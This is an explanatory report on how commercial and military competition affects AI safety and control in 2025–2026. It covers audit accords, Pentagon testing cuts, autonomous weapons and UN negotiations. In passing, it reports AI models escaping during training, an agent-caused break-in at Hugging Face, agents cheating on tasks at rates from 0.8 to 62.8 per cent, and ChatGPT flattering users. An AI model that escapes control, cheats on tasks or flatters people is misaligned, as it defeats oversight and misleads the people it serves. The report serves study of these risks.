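OpenAI paused training in late September after another escape, its second pause in three months, and held back the release of GPT-6.1. Altman said that the company would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI also launched a range of more independent AI products on 29 September and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, each stronger than what its developer had offered before. These releases do not contradict Amodei's plan, since he had said that progress would still seem fast, but they make it hard to tell whether anyone has slowed down.

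### An accord on audits and a lawsuit over speed

On 29 September, executives of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control to which they agreed:

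- Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

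The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Amodei called the accord only "a start". If the audits work, they could help with the control and deployment links without affecting the speed link.

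Like the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the arrangement separates the people who do the work from the people who check it. SUBSAFE's greatest strength was that a submarine could not go to sea until the safety office had approved its records. The accord is weaker on this point, because the outside auditor reports to the company's own directors and the company decides whether to release a model. Before the signing, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that such audits would be "company-controlled" until the companies published firm commitments. Evaluators and AI companies also share some investors and funders, according to Mills, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust a good result.

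An agreement among AI companies to limit the speed of development might be illegal. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman said companies could start on safety without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

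The lawsuit and Amodei's plan both rest on the premise that competition gives customers more capable models sooner, but they differ on whether that is desirable. The law also makes it harder for rivals to slow down. A company with no rivals could slow down without anyone's permission, but two companies that would both prefer to slow down have to avoid anything that looks like an agreement, so they lose the easiest way out of a prisoner's dilemma.

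In November Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. By December OpenAI was also asking for common rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate at each new threshold of ability. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. Like the makers of Covid-19 vaccines, both companies would rather have a rule that binds everyone than rely on their own restraint.

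### Different conduct in the same race

Companies in the same race produce AI systems that differ in how safe they are, so competition alone does not determine safety. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that gave AI agents a chance to cheat on a task.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
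| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst rate is almost 80 times the best. Two of the models come from Google, which faced the same competitors with both, so rivalry can't explain why one cheated eight times as often as the other. Developers evidently have a lot of freedom to make their systems more or less honest. But competition could still have raised every rate in the table. If it had doubled them all, the worst would still be almost 80 times the best.

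OpenAI ranked first only months after its agents had caused the most serious known incident, which is a reason for caution about what the test measures. The company may have improved its training after the incident, or a model that seldom cheats in 25 test scenarios may still behave badly in a long and unfamiliar task. Cheating rates are also weak evidence about other parts of safety, such as how well a company guards its computers.

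Moonshot, a Chinese company, gave up some performance to limit misuse. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot was behind the leading American companies, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that is behind would not weaken itself if that made it lose the race.

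The sacrifice was modest, however. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot kept 48 of the 57.5 points it could have gained, giving up about a sixth. Few ordinary customers want a model for breaking into computers, so Moonshot probably lost few sales. In November it also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the missing abilities back in.

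### When control helps to sell a product

One of the most commercially successful AI techniques began as research on control. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and the rival company DeepMind, among them Amodei and Leike, showed how to train an AI system on human judgements. People choose the better of two answers or actions produced by the system. A second system learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first system to produce what the second rates highly. The method lets people teach an AI system a goal they can recognise but can't easily write down.

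OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. The method made models better at following instructions and less likely to produce false or toxic text, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, safety work slows a developer down, whereas this work helped OpenAI get ahead. Competition then spread the technique through the industry within months, much faster than the American armed forces fitted safety devices to old nuclear weapons.

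Customers reward behaviour they can see and like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' ratings of answers. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong, but users in a trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. Selling a product that people enjoy had conflicted with keeping it under control. OpenAI found out quickly because the fault was visible in ordinary conversations, whereas a rare failure during internal testing would not be.

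Businesses may reward a different kind of safety than individual users do, since a company that lets an AI agent into its accounts can lose a lot if the agent misbehaves. Mills reports that some customers consider models they can run themselves safer than those of the leading laboratories, so a developer with a reputation for weak control could lose sales. This gives developers much more reason to prevent accidents that would harm their customers than accidents that would harm anyone else, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

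### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Critics suspect that calls to slow down serve the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules under a waiver from competition law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage.

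Anthropic has an interest in a slowdown, since one that preserved every company's position would benefit the leader most. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". But the wish to protect a lead does not explain everything that happened. Companies trailing Anthropic also supported the slowdown, although they may also have hoped to keep smaller competitors out. OpenAI held back a model and postponed its share sale, and Anthropic's staff had been raising the alarm before Amodei's essay appeared.

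A self-interested proposal can still reduce danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a secure lead is both richer and safer than one in a close contest. Which companies a rule would restrict matters more than the motive behind it. A limit on how fast AI can improve itself would restrict the most advanced developers first, and Amodei says Anthropic is among those already using AI to build their next models. Compulsory audits with the same fixed cost for everyone would burden smaller companies like Cohere most. Amodei's legislative proposals include both kinds of rule. Lawmakers could remove much of the advantage to large companies by requiring audits only for developers whose models pass a set level of ability.

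## What armed forces and governments have done with military AI

A company that slows down may lose customers, but a government may fear losing a war. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race but could still lead states to field systems before testing them properly. Events in 2025 and 2026 bear on both claims.

### Whether the term fits

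Scharre used a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. It requires states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and must do so because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 per cent, which can reach 20 or 25.

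The United States and China arguably met the conditions on strength and policy, but Scharre thought military AI did not meet the condition on spending. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment, also around 1 per cent of their official budget.

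American military spending has since grown much faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,073 billion and calls this the largest annual discretionary sum for defence in the country's history, adjusted for inflation. The equivalent act for 2026 provided about $839 billion, so the increase would be about 28 per cent before inflation. But Congress had given the Pentagon about $150 billion in one-off money in 2025. If all of that counts towards 2026, the increase would be only 8 to 9 per cent.

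Wallace's definition also requires the other side's military spending to grow abnormally fast. China announced a 7.2 per cent increase in its military budget for 2025, the same as in each of the previous two years. That is above his normal range but below the rate he counts as a race. China's official budget leaves out some military spending, so it is uncertain whether this part of the definition is met.

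Neither country spends most of its military budget on AI. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion, or a little over 1 per cent of the total. Spending on any new technology grows quickly from a small base, so fast growth in this item would not show an arms race.

By Wallace's standard, Scharre's conclusion still roughly holds, though less clearly than in 2021. A looser definition requires only that each state build up in response to the other, with no minimum rate of growth. Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and may lead them to respond.

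His warning about testing doesn't depend on the label, or on armed forces adopting AI quickly overall. A slow bureaucracy can still rush the testing that would have found faults. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, but the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight.

### Speed as American policy

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, in a memo on 9 January. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which could mean either that AI systems behave as intended or that the department's offices agree. The instruction covers control methods in either case, because he also listed test and evaluation among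 the possible "blockers" to remove.

Several of his orders turn this preference into procedure:

- The armed forces should be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Officials must report how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions.

He did not ask for any measure of accidents or failures. The 30 days are in addition to any testing the developer did before release, but those tests may not cover military uses. The 30 days also leave little time to find problems that emerge slowly, as some of GPT-4's did.

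The memo is good evidence that officials use rivalry to justify haste, but weaker evidence that a particular rival caused the haste, because the unclassified text names no other country. Hegseth attributed the race to accelerating innovation in the American private sector, a kind of domestic cause that Wallace excluded. He also wrote that the United States was ahead and treated that lead as a reason to go faster, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a secure lead allows a developer to be careful.

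President Trump's later order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), gives more weight to control. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Trump gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and told agencies to prioritise research on controllability. He also told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". If they follow these instructions, competition will have sped up both the technology and the work on controlling it.

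On 30 September, the day after the signing of the White House Accord, Hegseth announced a new command to spread autonomous and robotic weapons throughout the armed forces. Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planners noted that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

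### Fewer people to oversee testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. Like the safety office in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, it is independent of the people building them, but it can't stop the armed services from fielding a weapon that performs badly.

Hegseth ordered cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of the office's functions were redundant and affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order reduced the staff from 94 to 46. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the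 government for Congress, later counted the authorised civilian posts, and the table uses the counts from its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
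| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two thirds of these posts within weeks, and by January it had regained about a quarter of the lost posts. It also cut the number of programmes it oversaw from 265 to 173, for several reasons. It therefore went from about one civilian post for every three programmes to one for every four. GAO found that, even with fewer programmes, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some of them.

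The auditors also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster acquisition route, where secrecy or speed may leave the fewest other checks.

This is the clearest sign in the American case that a control method was weakened, because officials said they wanted speed when they made the cuts, and auditors measured the effect. But the same administration also cut staff in 2025 at many civilian agencies, which had no military rival, so it might have cut the testing office even without an arms race. The office was also not in a strong position on AI before the cuts. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the Pentagon's ways of testing AI fell far short of ensuring that it was safe.

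### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires all weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats have described this standard as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

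Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the steps and a working group to guide officials through them, but no major new limits.

Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen do not need these reviews, so whether a weapon needs one can depend on what counts as choosing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a group of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether a swarm that then hunts for them one by one would still be attacking the operator's chosen targets or would be selecting its own.

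Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the deadline fell in early September, and the directive had become central to an argument in Washington over whether existing safeguards were adequate.

The reviews are required by department policy, not statute, so Hegseth's waiver board could in principle set them aside. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June 2026 would write them into law. The draft also requires ways for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms and records of how a weapon selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A central register would collect failures and near misses, the kind of information that engineers working on nuclear weapons lacked reliable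 access to for decades.

The draft bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it is evidently meant to achieve both faster adoption and stricter control. But it would make the testing office responsible for checking these weapons in the same year that the Pentagon proposed to cut the office's budget by two thirds.

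AI companies can also control military AI by forbidding some uses of their models. In February 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's strategy calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use", and under Trump's order, no company may be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on. Commanders have reason to want these rules, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon in the middle of a war, but the rules also remove a check that did not depend on the chain of command.

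### Chinese aims and testing rules

China has also combined ambitions for AI with promises to control it. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan included military uses, such as support for command decisions, and a goal of being able to assess and control the safety of AI by 2025. In its 2019 defence white paper, China warned that its armed forces faced technological surprise and a widening technology gap, and accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority.

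China's rules on testing military equipment, signed by President Xi Jinping as head of the armed forces, took effect in February 2022. They cover all equipment, not just AI, and require performance tests, then operational tests before general issue, and further assessment once equipment is in service. On paper, they strengthened China's operational testing three years before the Pentagon cut its own testing office.

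In a paper submitted to the United Nations talks in 2021, China urged states to keep weapons under human control and make sure people could shut them down at any time. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. He was speaking about AI in general, but the speech shows that concern about control had reached the top of the government.

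It is much harder to find out what Chinese forces do. No Chinese body publishes audits like the GAO's, so a similar cut in testing staff might go unnoticed abroad. Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese military journals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of their articles in 2024 and found Chinese experts doubting whether their armed forces had the data, sensors and testing systems needed for dependable military AI. These experts may have been seeking bigger budgets, but they clearly saw reliability as a problem for China too.

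### Autonomy in the war in Ukraine

Electronic jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards autonomous drones. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds before impact, but a drone that can steer itself to the target no longer needs the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

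In February 2025 Russia deployed an attack drone called the V2U. Just Security reports that it can apparently find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and even if the drone can select targets, that does not show how often Russian forces let it do so.

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their course if they lost radio contact and use computer vision to identify targets, but operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens.

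This arrangement largely avoids the trade-off between control and performance. If an operator had to confirm every attack at the last moment, jamming would make the drone useless. Choosing the target earlier keeps a person in charge of the most important decision and reduces performance much less. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this means that even a bitter enemy has less reason to abandon safety, because keeping it takes away less performance. The design works less well against moving targets, which may be gone when the drone arrives.

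The war almost certainly brought these weapons into use sooner, but mainly because of jamming and the fighting itself, not a competition to build better AI. Ukraine would have wanted drones that could resist jamming even if Russia had had no autonomous weapons.

### Using the rival as an argument

The usual argument against slowing down AI is that China would carry on, so American restraint would give China the lead without making anyone safer. Trump made a version of this argument in his June order, writing that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy while competitors deployed AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". AI companies called for a slowdown in September, and the White House Accord that followed provided for audits but set no limit on speed.

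The argument is strongest if the two countries are close in capability and China's progress doesn't depend on American work. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American discoveries, as the follower does in Gan's model, an American pause would slow them too. The argument also assumes that China would refuse any agreement. China has publicly supported human control, which doesn't prove that it would accept an agreement but gives American negotiators a stated position to test.

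A rival's carelessness is a poor reason to test less. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress, predicted that Russia and China would probably field less rigorously tested systems than the United States. It concluded that the United States should test more thoroughly and warn others that unsafe systems could accidentally escalate a conflict. Tiokhin and Derex similarly calculated that players facing a hasty competitor did better by checking more. This reasoning fails if speed alone decides the contest. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made decisions, even bad ones, faster than people could.

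Scharre replies that talk of an arms race can help cause one. If American leaders say they are in a race, Chinese planners may expect them to skip tests and feel they must do the same. He therefore advised governments to avoid the phrase and to invest visibly in testing, to show rivals that they valued safety. Hegseth's strategy goes against the first part of this advice by referring to "the AI arms race" as a fact. China's 2019 white paper similarly justified faster modernisation by pointing to American ambitions.

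The history of the atomic bomb shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can sustain a huge programme. There is less evidence that what leaders call the AI competition changes what governments do. Both countries would probably watch each other's weapons, budgets and company announcements closely whatever their leaders called it.

### Reasons for commanders to want control

Armed forces have their own reasons to be careful. A weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition and may kill their own soldiers, and commanders can't plan operations with a weapon if they can't predict what it will do. For these reasons, military equipment is often sturdier than the civilian equivalent, even when that makes it heavier or harder to use.

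Some forces use less autonomy than their weapons allow. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. Weapons that can attack autonomously also predate the present rivalry. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars unaided since the early 1990s, and it did not set off a rush to automate all weapons.

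Armed forces' demand for reliable systems is only a limited safeguard, because they tolerate some fatal accidents. More than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the US armed forces. Commanders also have less reason to prevent harm to foreign civilians, or accidental escalation that begins far from their units, than to prevent harm to their own troops.

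Governments have accepted a few limits on military AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much, because each already wanted to prevent an unauthorised launch while keeping the ability to order one (the "always/never" requirement). Governments find it harder to agree on limits that would reduce performance in battle.

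### The United Nations talks

The main international negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 1995 its members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Rival countries can therefore sometimes agree to control a weapon before it spreads. But blinding lasers would have offered few military advantages over other weapons, whereas autonomy can multiply the number of drones that hit their targets.

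The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Decisions require consensus, so either country could block the majority.

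*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the conference, describes how supporters of such rules gave way during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, both phrases had been removed. The final text, agreed on 21 November, asks a group of experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

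States will decide whether the result should be binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even if the experts finish on time, an agreement will come almost four years after Russia deployed the V2U, and more than 30 years after the Harpy. Rivalry explains part of this gap, because Russia is fighting a war in which autonomy helps it and the United States wants to keep its technological advantage. The consensus rule explains another part, since it lets one state block a text that nearly all the others support. Løvold thinks governments serious about binding rules will now have to negotiate elsewhere. There they could adopt a treaty by majority vote, but it would not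 bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.
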